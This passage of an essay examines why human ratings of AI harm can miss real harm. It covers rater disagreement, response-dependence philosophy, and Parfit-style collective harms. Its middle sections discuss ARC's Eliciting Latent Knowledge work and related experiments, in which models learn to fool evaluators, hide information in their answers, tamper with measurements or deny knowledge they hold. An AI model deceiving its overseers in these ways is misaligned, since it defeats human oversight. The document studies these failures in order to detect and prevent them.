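Interviews suggested that the three raters applied different standards. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold response would make the person close the chat and not try again. The third wanted the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 for making its limits clear. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement is about values and that better measurement can't remove it. That seems too strong, because whether cold responses drive people away is a factual question that a study could answer. The figures may also be low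 partly because the responses were much alike, which lowers this statistic.

Raters can agree much more closely when the question is narrower. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how chatbots handled suicide risk, using a rubric with categories such as "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". Their agreement was about 0.77, and it was almost the same, 0.76, when an AI judge, GPT-4o, was added as a rater. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the psychiatrists' figures. Some of this agreement also comes from using a rubric that defines in advance what counts as harmful, and clinicians who apply it consistently will repeat any mistake it contains.

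Verdicts also change when the same judge has more information. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected chatbot advice on health and money, including whether to pay off debt or invest. OpenAI's o3, acting as the judge, scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, first without any information about the user and then with a profile of them. For highly vulnerable users, such as those with little money, poor health and nobody to help them, the average fell from about 5, "safe", to about 3, "somewhat unsafe". The size of the drop is doubtful, because o3's instructions said that answers to highly vulnerable users might score a point lower than the other rules implied. But the direction is plausible, since advice to invest is riskier for someone with no spare cash.

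The researchers then included up to five facts about the user in the question so that the chatbot could adapt its answer, but this did not fully close the gap. A rater who sees only the conversation may therefore approve advice that would look unsafe to someone who knew the user.

### Which explains which

Some concepts depend on judges. On a common view, something is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in normal light. Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for such concepts in 1989. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) gives the general scheme, which specifies who responds, what their response is and under what conditions. These closely resemble the settings of "judged harmful". A verdict-based theory of harm holds that, if the settings are chosen well enough, being harmful is the same as being judged harmful.

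Even if the best judges were always right about harm, that would not show that their verdicts make things harmful. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and no others. Euthyphro thinks the actions are pious because the gods love them, whereas Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious. We can likewise ask whether things are harmful because suitable judges say so, or whether the judges say so because the things are harmful.

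Crispin Wright devised a test for such questions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out in detail. For the best judgements to determine what a concept applies to, four conditions must hold:

1. Anyone who grasps the concept can know, without investigating, that judgements made in the best conditions are correct.
2. One can describe those conditions in substance, without saying "whatever it takes to be right".
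3. The description doesn't presuppose the facts that the judgements are supposed to determine.
4. Nothing else explains the match between judgement and fact better.

Wright thinks that colour passes the test but shape fails it. However carefully people examine a tile that looks square, measuring it with a ruler and protractor can show that it isn't. We know only from experience that judgements of shape by sight usually match measurements.

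Harm resembles shape in this respect. The LEAP trial contradicted expert advice on peanuts, and nobody could have known just from understanding the word "harmful" whether expert opinion would match its results. A fully informed judge who called front sleeping harmful would give the deaths as the reason, and those deaths would have occurred whatever anyone thought. So Socrates has the order right on matters of fact. The order is less clear when the question is what makes a life go well. Whether someone is better off with fewer seizures or fewer side effects may depend partly on what that person would want if they knew what both were like.

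Philip Pettit's version of response-dependence allows for objective facts. On his view, people's responses fix which property the word "red" refers to, but that property may be a physical feature of surfaces. Applied to harm, this would mean that typical verdicts help give "harmful" its meaning, but any particular verdict could still be wrong.

The meaning of other words depends more on people's reactions. If nearly everyone who hears a joke takes offence, that largely settles whether it is offensive. Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit for scoring online comments, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Its score estimates how likely a reader is to see the comment that way. When a quantity is defined like this, readers' verdicts almost determine its value.

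Even "offensive" can mean that something merits offence, not just that it causes it. Koons, in *Response Dependence*, distinguishes accounts of morality on which an action must merit a certain response from those that mention only the response. Someone who says that an audience was too easily offended means that the offence wasn't merited. But the contrast with harm remains. If people stopped minding rude comments, those comments would no longer drive anyone away and so would no longer be toxic in Perspective's sense, whereas if everyone came to approve of reply A, people who followed it would still have seizures. Simon Blackburn makes a similar point about morality, that if everybody came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, the right description would be "everybody has deteriorated", not that maltreating animals had become permissible.

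Defenders of response-dependence can answer Blackburn by tying the concept to actual people in actual normal conditions. Grass would then stay green even if everyone's colour vision changed. The same move would stop a future change of taste from making reply A harmless, but it doesn't protect against mistakes that people already make.

### The case for aiming at ideal verdicts

The best case for a verdict-based view does not rely on hurried raters. David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, proposed that values are whatever we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. For him the ideal conditions were those of the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. In 1952 Roderick Firth had described an ideal observer who knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine them, and is impartial, calm and consistent. Applied to harm, the argument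 has three premises:

1. People misjudge harm only when they lack facts, reason badly or fail to appreciate what an outcome is like for the person affected.
2. An ideal judge has none of these faults, so ideal verdicts and harm coincide.
3. With enough information, time and training, actual verdicts can come close to ideal ones.

If all three are true, developers lose nothing by aiming at verdicts, and they gain a target that accounts for people's own values, which no measurement of outcomes can do alone.

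The first premise needs "lack facts" and "reason badly" to cover a lot. If they cover anything that might lead to a wrong answer, the premise is true but uninformative, like the statement that an ideal thermometer always shows the right temperature. *Response-Dependence Theories* therefore requires that the conditions be described without simply defining them as whatever guarantees the right response. Wright found that moral judgement can't meet this requirement. Judging whether a remark was culpably insensitive takes suitable moral principles, and deciding which principles are suitable already requires answers to moral questions.

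Harm does better, but only in part. We can list many of the facts an ideal judge needs, such as whether the seizure happened and whether it would have happened anyway, without using the word "harmful". But the judge must also weigh seizures against side effects, and requiring the judge to weigh them correctly would assume the answer. Firth's list avoids this by naming traits such as impartiality, but nothing then guarantees that every judge with those traits will reach the same verdict, or that the verdict will be right.

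Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this lack of convergence a recurring problem for such theories. Alfano, in *A Danger of Definition*, points out that one way of revising Euthyphro's definitions has the odd result that nothing is pious or impious if the gods agree about nothing. Similarly, if harm required a unanimous verdict from ideal judges and they split over reply A, the reply would be neither harmful nor harmless, even for a user who had a seizure. One could avoid this by letting each person's ideal verdict settle what harms that person. The psychiatrists' interviews show that experts can hold different standards, but not that the differences would survive unlimited information and reflection.

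The second premise faces a different difficulty, which Robert Shope called the conditional fallacy in 1978. A definition commits this fallacy when it explains a fact by what would happen under certain conditions but overlooks that those conditions would change the fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. Judging its colour properly requires light, but when someone turns on the light, the chameleon turns green. The best verdict is then "green", although the chameleon was red in the dark.

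A similar problem can arise with reply A if the ideal judge is the user, fully informed, because nobody else knows how much the side effects matter to them. A fully informed user would know the danger of stopping suddenly, ignore the reply, and truthfully say that it does them no harm. But it does harm the actual user, who lacks that information.

Wright deals with the chameleon by claiming only that judgement and fact match when the best conditions hold, but this leaves out the uninformed user, who most needs protection. A more promising repair, familiar from Peter Railton's work on value, is to have the informed version of the user judge on behalf of the uninformed one. The informed user can then correctly say that reply A would harm someone who didn't know better. But this verdict is correct because of what would happen to the uninformed user, which again suggests that the harm explains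 the verdict.

The third premise is the weakest. LEAP needed 640 children and about five years to answer one question about one food. Even a perfect record of what happened to a user would not show what would have happened if they had read reply B. Nobody knows how to put a rater through ideal reflection. Some people hope to leave the hardest questions to wiser future selves, but that would not provide labels for training a model today. Developers can still move up the ladder by giving raters more time, relevant studies and some knowledge of the user. The first steps may correct many errors, although nobody can tell from the ratings alone how many remain.

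Even if the theory is true and harm is whatever ideal judges would call harmful, the developers of the imaginary 1975 chatbot could have asked only ordinary raters and experts, and a model trained on their verdicts would have told parents to put babies to sleep on their front. The theory equates R*, what the developer truly wants, with an ideal verdict, but it doesn't bring R-human, what raters report, any closer to that verdict. Actual ratings are still evidence about harm, and how good that evidence is depends on who gave the ratings, what they knew and when. Developers who record these details with each label can find the verdicts that relied on a mistaken belief and ask again when better evidence appears.

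## Why labelled cases may not settle which concept a model learned

Suppose a developer corrected every mistaken label, so that a reply is labelled "harmful" if and only if it leaves someone worse off. A model trained on those labels may have learned to recognise harm or what raters call harmful, since the two never differ on these replies. The labels can't show which it learned, and the difference appears only when a new reply would fool the raters.

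Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined this problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example concerns the theft of a diamond rather than harm, which keeps the facts simple because the diamond is either in the room or not.

### The diamond in the SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system includes a predictor, a model that takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record next. People watch these videos and judge how good they look, and the developers train a model to predict the judgements. As in RLHF, these predictions guide the system, which searches for actions whose predicted video will get a good judgement.

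People can follow some of the action sequences from start to finish, but others are far too complicated. One of those might let a thief carry off the diamond while a picture of it covers the camera lens. The video would look the same as one from a plan that stops the thief, so both plans would get the same verdict. Extra cameras would help only until the search found actions that fooled them too.

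Christiano and colleagues wanted to use information already inside the predictor. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has gone, the predictor must represent the picture over the lens somewhere in its calculations, even though it outputs only a video of a diamond. They call this information latent knowledge. If people could ask whether the diamond is still in the room and get an answer based on this knowledge, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

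To get such answers, developers would give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in words. They would train the reporter on cases where people are sure what happened, for instance because a weak AI ran the vault and tampered with the camera only in obvious ways. They would hope it also answers truthfully when people are not sure.

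### Two reporters with the same score

This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, a person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in the thief's bag or out of the country, while the predictor might record what is at each point in space. The translator searches those points for the diamond and reports which of the person's options fits. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and reports what a person would conclude from them.

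| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases resemble the first two rows, where both reporters are right. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far a model's answers are from the labels. The two reporters have the same loss, so something other than the labels must determine which one training produces.

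### The same problem with harm

In the case of harm, the text of a reply takes the place of the video, and the user's welfare takes the place of the diamond. The model could learn the concept of replies that leave the user worse off, or the concept of replies that raters, shown the text, would say leave the user worse off. A label is correct when the raters' verdict matches the fact, so both concepts apply to the same replies among those labelled correctly. They diverge on cases such as reply A, which congratulates a person with epilepsy on stopping their tablets.

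Adding more labelled cases may not break such a tie. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one instead. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. It would also pass a thousand more tests with equal numbers, but it would fail a test of 1 + 2.

Testing whether a model learned "harmful" or "judged harmful" requires a dangerous reply that fools raters but is still labelled "harmful". The raters it fools can't supply that label. A clinical trial or a better-informed expert sometimes can, but the model may then learn to predict what the expert would say. ARC considered several ways of getting better labels, and for each one it could describe a model that simulates the better-informed labeller.

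### Two hundred predictable mistakes

If every label is correct, a model that detects harm and a model that predicts raters' verdicts fit the labels equally well. Real labels contain mistakes, and when the mistakes are predictable, the model that predicts verdicts fits better. Suppose raters label 10,000 replies and get 200 wrong, all of them warm, confident replies that encourage people to stop a medicine and that raters call harmless. A model that predicts verdicts can learn this pattern and match all 10,000 labels, while a model that correctly detects harm will disagree with 200 of them.

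| | Mismatches on 9,800 correct labels | Mismatches on 200 mistaken labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that tracks harm | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Model that tracks raters' verdicts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first model is right about all 10,000 replies, but training counts its 200 disagreements with the labels as errors. The second model matches every label, so it scores better in training even though the raters are right only 98 percent of the time.

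This happens only if the mistakes follow a pattern. If raters had mislabelled 200 replies at random, say by pressing the wrong key, neither model could predict which ones, and each would miss about 200. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on image-and-text models that improve themselves, similarly distinguishes label errors unrelated to the input, which leave the best solution unchanged even when fairly common, from errors concentrated on a model's existing mistakes, which reinforce those mistakes. Raters tend to make patterned mistakes when the task is too hard for them. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) traces errors under weak supervision to faulty reasoning and social biases, and warns that standard remedies for random noise may not fix them.

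Information theory puts a size on the simulator's advantage. A model that expects 2 percent of labels to contradict it, but can't tell which, needs this many bits to account for 10,000 labels:

10,000 × (−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02) ≈ 1,414

A model that predicts every label needs almost no bits to correct its errors. If training also favoured simpler models, the concept of harm would have to take at least 1,414 fewer bits to specify than the concept of a rater's verdict to offset that advantage. With a million labels and the same error rate, the saving would have to be about 141,000 bits, so more labels from the same raters make the problem worse.

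No real model predicts every mistake in the labels. But a simulator will still match more labels than a model that tracks harm itself if the mistaken labels it predicts outnumber the correct labels it gets wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that the best possible predictor of the labels will always involve a model of the person who gives them. Christiano and colleagues consider mistaken labels the easier part of the problem. They see several ways to remove or tolerate the mistakes, but even if every label were correct, the labels would still fit both concepts equally well.

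### Removing the mistakes

One of their suggestions is to penalise only confident mistakes. For each answer from the reporter, the developers generate an alternative and ask a person to compare the two. The reporter loses one point if its answer is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the raters in the example were unsure about 150 of the 200 replies they mislabelled. Those 150 would no longer count against the model that tracks harm, but the raters' 50 confident mistakes still would.

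An AI critic could reduce the number further by pointing out how a rater might be wrong. It only has to make the rater unsure enough to give no verdict, not convince them of the right answer, because a missing verdict does no damage. Christiano and colleagues expect this to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both what will happen and what people will think. In 1975 such a critic might have pointed raters to the published studies of babies' sleeping position. It would have had to work out the chemistry before it could warn anyone about CFCs in 1973.

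They also suggest looking for the few labels that disproportionately influence how the model treats disputed cases, then rechecking or discarding them. This works best if training already favors the translator, so that nothing but a few bad labels supports the simulator.

The error rate that training can tolerate depends on how many labels it needs. Christiano and colleagues reason that if 10,000 labels are enough, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would do. If training needs a billion, the rate may have to be near one in a billion, which they think great care might achieve. But they have in mind questions like whether a diamond is on a pedestal. Verdicts on harm are much further from such low error rates, since expert and crowd verdicts differed on about a third of the conversations that Aroyo and colleagues studied.

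### Looking for a tie-breaker

If all the mistakes were gone, the outcome would depend on what kind of model training tends to find. Many researchers hope that training favours accurate concepts anyway. A model that has read medical textbooks already represents the fact that suddenly stopping epilepsy tablets can bring on seizures, and using that fact may be easier than working out how a rater would react to the text. John Wentworth has suggested more generally that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", which would be easier to draw out of them. But language models learn from text that people wrote and get very good at predicting what people would say, so "what a rater would call harmful" may be as natural a concept for them as harm.

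To avoid relying on this hope, Christiano and colleagues looked for a property that a developer could reward during training and that the translator would always have more of than the simulator. They treated the search as a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other describes a possible situation where that method would produce the simulator.

The simulator can be simpler than the translator, even though it needs a model of how people reason and the translator needs only a dictionary between two descriptions of the world. The dictionary gets longer as the AI's description gets more detailed, but the model of human reasoning doesn't. The paper illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The people in the example can't see the cells and know only larger objects that drift across the grid. A translator has to spell out the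 exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its length grows as fast as the pattern does. A simulator needs only the rules by which people expect the objects to behave, which grow more slowly, so it is simpler if the objects are large enough.

Speed is more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the simulator has to reason through the case as a person would. But the simulator may still be faster if that reasoning is quick on the training cases. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly chosen set of hard cases would give the translator a lasting advantage.

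They also considered the order in which the predictor computes events. If a thief takes the diamond and the picture over the lens tears an hour later, the theft is determined before what viewers will believe. A penalty for using later steps of the calculation would then favour the translator. But if the thief covers the lens first and decides afterwards whether to steal, what viewers will believe is determined before what happens to the diamond. Harmful advice usually follows this second order. A rater's verdict depends on the text of the reply, which is complete before the user has done anything, while the seizure may come three weeks later. Such a penalty could therefore push a model of harm toward the simulator.

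A last idea was to compare a reporter's answers across cases. If two thefts are nearly identical but only one is visible, a reporter that mentions only the visible one looks suspicious. But a simulator could learn to give answers that pass whatever consistency checks people can apply.

These counterexamples only have to be possible. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however a powerful AI represents the world, because they fear that a merely adequate one could fail suddenly as systems improve. So a counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show that the method would usually fail. Christiano put the chance that a fully general solution exists at perhaps 50 percent.

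### The prize entries

In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. A proposal won a prize if it overcame every counterexample that ARC had listed so far. ARC answered each family of proposals with at least one counterexample, though not all of these were new. Five examples are:

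| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same | A simulator picks at random among the stories that fit the video |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | True answers carry useful information | The reporter encodes information in its phrasing, or in answers nobody can check |
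| Penalise large changes in the answer when the predictor's state changes little | The simulator's answers jump at the point where people stop noticing the theft | The predictor stores facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Keeping a truthful reporter truthful should take only small updates | A predictor develops a new way of modelling the world, for which a simulator is easier to add |
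| Train on more and more careful evaluators | The series of verdicts approaches the truth | The model learns to predict an evaluator who is more careful still but can be fooled |

The third proposal comes from a case in which a thief repeatedly puts up a screen in front of the camera, taking half as long each time. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames. A translator gives almost the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, but a simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe".

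Developers could try something similar to the last proposal with a chatbot's replies. They could label some replies with the verdicts of hurried raters, others with those of experts, and others with those of experts who had read all the studies, in the hope that the model would continue the series to the truth. It might instead continue to an imaginary expert who had read slightly more. That would have been a great improvement for advice on babies' sleep in 1975, but it would not have helped with a danger that this expert would also miss.

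Some of the counterexamples required the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to make extra assumptions. For example, a reporter can hide information in consistent answers only if it finds facts that nothing else in the scene determines. ARC considered this a substantial additional pessimistic assumption about the world, so it awarded prizes to proposals that forced it to assume this much.

### How trained models behave

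Experiments can test how often real models behave like simulators. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models in place of fallible human raters. They trained a small model on correct answers, let it label new examples, and trained a larger model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on those labels, mistakes included. They then compared this student with an identical large model trained on correct labels:

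share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (model trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60 percent of answers right, the student 75 percent and the model trained on correct labels 90 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and that model. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would also get 60 percent right, so it would recover none of the gap.

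On language tasks, GPT-4 trained with a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2 typically recovered about half the performance gap, so it did much more than imitate its supervisor. Students generally agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which shows that they copied some mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it picked up more of the supervisor's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels, raised the typical recovery from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent for the largest student with the smallest supervisor.

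The students did much worse as reward models, usually recovering only about 10 percent of the gap. That test treated human preferences as the correct labels, so even full recovery would have reached only what raters report (R-human), not what the developer wants (R*).

The finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes may also be too optimistic. Burns and colleagues point out that their students had no particular practice at imitating small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Those models may therefore copy human mistakes much more easily.

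Other researchers have looked inside models for knowledge that the output doesn't reflect. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" did. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They fitted probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to examples with Alice. Those examples can't distinguish a probe that finds the correct answer from one that finds what the model is about to output, which is a small-scale version of ARC's tie.

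In the models' middle layers, the probes mostly kept finding the correct answer when Bob's name appeared. In later layers they sometimes followed the model's wrong output instead. The researchers also trained the probes on only Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.53 for probes fitted to Bob's mistaken answers and 0.87 for probes fitted to correct answers. So the probes often tracked the correct answer even when their training cases didn't separate it from the model's output, though this depended on the layer.

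Roger and colleagues built a version of the SmartVault in code, in which a robber may remove a diamond from a list while other commands make the vault appear to contain it. This was one of four datasets, each with simple cases where the measurements could be trusted and harder cases where someone might have tampered with them. On most datasets, at least one detection method beat simple baselines, but no method matched a model trained on the true answers, and none did much better than the baselines at spotting faulty programs. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters.

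Their most troubling result came from stories about an AI that either earns a profit or fools its auditor into believing it did. Probes trained only on the simple, trusted stories tended to rank fake successes above real ones. The researchers had deliberately made this dataset misleading, with many stories in which the AI earns real money by hacking or forgery. Still, the result shows that a detector trained on easy, correctly labelled cases can do worse than chance on hard ones.

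Later work has used a wider range of methods. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to hint at a secret word without stating it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by much the same group, used models that act on a fact, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it. Writing the opening words of the model's answer and letting it continue worked best. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within a model to report what the model knows. *MechELK* (2026) reports finding the relevant knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive.

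This is good evidence that models often hold accurate information that their answers conceal, and that people can often extract it. But in tests like these, the researchers could tell when a method had worked because they had planted the secret or already knew the correct answers. They have no known correct answer to check against when a reply fools every available rater.

### What a truthful reporter could tell a rater

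Even a perfect direct translator would answer only some of a rater's questions. Christiano and colleagues aim at what they call narrow elicitation, which covers questions that already make sense to the person asking and would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knew what had happened. One such question is whether the diamond is in the room. Another is whether a chair that looks the same as it did a minute ago was left untouched or swapped for a lookalike. Narrow elicitation excludes questions built on a muddled concept. For example, if people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, the question of whether there was miasma at a party may have no definite answer.

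They also place the question "How good are the consequences of action A?" far outside narrow elicitation, and their plan for steering a powerful AI avoids that question. People would use the reporter to check plain facts about the near future, such as whether they will be fed and unhurt tomorrow, and would leave harder judgements to their future selves, who could do the same. The plan needs a separate defence against manipulation too subtle for those people to notice.

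A rater comparing replies A and B could therefore ask how much stopping the tablets raises the risk of a seizure, or whether this user is likely to stop them after reading reply A. The answers would help estimate the probabilities in Richens and colleagues' formula for harm, but they would not determine which action is the default or how this user weighs seizures against side effects. A model might have learned some of the user's preferences from the conversation, but if the user has never had to make that trade-off, there may be no unambiguous fact to report.

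A reporter also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If someone had trained a model in 1973 on everything then in print and asked it whether CFCs were destroying ozone, a truthful reporter could have warned them only if the model had worked out the effect of the chlorine for itself, which Lovelock had not done.

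## Harms too small, too scattered or too late for raters to see

A rater reads one output at a time, soon after the model has written it. Even a careful rater judging an honest model cannot see some harms this way. One output may add so little damage, or carry so small a risk, that it looks harmless on its own. Damage may also come weeks after the rater has given a verdict.

### Harmless torturers and stolen beans

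In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In the "bad old days", each torturer turned the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a difference that the victim could feel, but together they took the victim from mild pain to severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses one button, which turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims end up in the same pain as before, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse.

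Jonathan Glover told a similar story in 1975. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to have lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's plateful. The next week each plate holds 100 baked beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover as saying that the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm".

Glover thought they were wrong about that. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains his principle of divisibility, which counts a contribution too small to notice as a fraction of the harm that people can notice. By that count, each bandit has taken 100 of the 10,000 beans, or one villager's lunch. The principle applies where harm grows gradually, in steps too small for people to sense. It doesn't apply to something like an election, where a sharp boundary separates winning from losing and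 most single votes change nothing.

The thousand torturers turn a thousand switches each, so raters could judge all million turns one by one and never report any harm. A chatbot might do similar harm by making every answer about health more reassuring than the facts justify, but by too little for any reader to notice. One such answer would change nobody's plans, but someone who read several a day for a year might come to worry too little about their symptoms.

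Training could even encourage this. If 51 of 100 raters prefer the slightly more reassuring version, the two versions' scores differ by ln(51/49), or 0.04, under the Bradley-Terry formula. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of the reassuring version by e^(0.04/0.02), or about 7. Real training has a smaller effect, but it still favors the wording that raters barely prefer, and nothing counteracts this because the harm doesn't affect the scores.

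### Can an unnoticed difference be a harm?

Parfit argues that a harm can be too small for anyone to notice, starting with the example of a benefit. A thousand men lie in the desert with painful thirst, and a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart. The water will be shared equally among the men, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Once each man has a tenth of a pint, he can't notice an addition that small.

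Suppose that pain can't become less bad unless the person could notice the difference. Then the 101st pint doesn't relieve anyone's pain, and neither does the 102nd. After 900 such steps, a man who drinks a whole pint would be in as much pain as if he had drunk a tenth of one, which is absurd. So either pain can lessen without the person being able to notice, or "at least as bad as" doesn't carry over from one step to the next. Parfit prefers the first explanation, since someone might mind a pain slightly less without being able to tell. But he argues that on either view an act can be wrong because of its unnoticeable effects.

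Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, finds it hard to believe that pain could get worse without feeling worse, and argues that some of the steps must be noticeable. His version has one victim and a thousand switches. Asked about pain, the victim answers "no" with every switch off and "yes" with every switch on. If each setting felt exactly like the one before, the answer would never change, so at least one must feel different from its neighbour. The difference may be slight. The victim might report mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10, or notice a difference only when comparing each setting with no current.

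Kagan argues that a torturer can't know whether flipping their own switch makes a difference, but the chance that it does counts against flipping it. He gives the example of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Only one purchase in 25 triggers an order, so the expected effect of a purchase is 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) similarly argues that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger a large one, and that the expected result is much the same either way.

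According to Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky objects that arguments like Kagan's rely on questionable claims about how reliably people report their experiences, and on controversial views about vague concepts. For example, a victim near the borderline might switch their answer from "no" to "yes" without feeling any different.

Elga offers an argument that doesn't depend on reports. Suppose a fair draw will set the machine to a level from 0 to 999, and someone offers to raise the result by one, so that it falls between 1 and 1,000. If no level is worse than the one below it, the change can't leave the victim worse off, whatever number comes up. But levels 1 to 999 are equally likely either way, so the only overall effect is to replace a 1-in-1,000 chance of no pain with a 1-in-1,000 chance of agony, which is clearly worse. A torturer therefore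 can't claim both that no level is worse than the one below and that an act is permissible whenever it is certain to leave the victim no worse off. The argument works without identifying which levels are worse.

In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky also criticises Parfit's suggestion that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. She asks why an act that makes no difference to the harm should count as part of the set, and points out that Parfit later admitted that his detailed rules for membership excluded the acts he wanted to include. She suggests instead that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it doesn't change the outcome by itself, and repeats this suggestion in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023).

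These views have different implications for developers who collect verdicts on single outputs. If Glover and Parfit are right, a slightly misleading answer does a very small amount of harm, and a rater who can choose only "harmful" or "harmless" has to round it to zero. If Kagan is right, most such answers are harmless and a few are not, but raters can't pick out the few by reading them. Even in his example, it would take about 15,000 reports at each setting to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a difference between 10 and 11 reports of discomfort in 100. If Nefsky is right, an answer can contribute to harm even though nobody would be better off without it, so asking raters whether a particular answer leaves someone worse off would miss that contribution.

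Developers can avoid much of this dispute because one policy produces all the answers. The developer is therefore more like a torturer in the bad old days, who turned one victim's switch a thousand times and plainly harmed that victim. The developer can ask whether the policy's answers together leave people worse off than another policy's would. The dispute returns if a harm builds up from many companies' products, each contributing too little to notice.

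### One more serious harm in 10,000 conversations

Other harms are serious for the person who suffers them but too rare for a rater to come across. Suppose a new style of answer raises the rate of serious harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 conversations:

| | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harms expected in 500 conversations | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Chance of at least one in 500 conversations | 5% | 10% |
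| Serious harms expected in 100 million conversations | 10,000 | 20,000 |

A rater who reads 500 conversations in the new style can expect to see 0.05 more cases of serious harm than in 500 in the old style, and will most likely see none in either. Over 100 million conversations, the new style seriously harms 10,000 more people.

Pooling many raters' work helps only on a large scale. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000, with the same 80 percent chance as before, takes about 235,000 conversations in each style, even if raters recognise every serious harm from the text, which they would not do with reply A. Asking more raters to judge the same 500 conversations wouldn't help, since the rare cases probably aren't among them.

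Parfit says that if nuclear engineers ignored any chance of one in a million, there would fairly soon be a catastrophe. Suppose there are 100 reactors, each with 100 parts that have a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing disastrously. Over 100 days, that makes a million such chances, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates such probabilities and their consequences, handles supposedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's framework does.

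Some philosophers distrust expected values in these cases. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses Mark Budolfson's objection that a supply chain may have buffers, so a shopper who knew the details could be almost sure that one purchase wouldn't affect the next order. The objection matters for harms that appear only after many contributions accumulate. It has less force for the rare harms in the table if each conversation carries an independent risk.

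If the new style also makes every conversation slightly more pleasant, raters will see that benefit in all 500 and probably won't see the harm in any. People can reasonably disagree about whether 100 million slightly better conversations are worth 10,000 serious harms, but a developer who relies on ratings would make that trade without knowing about the harms.

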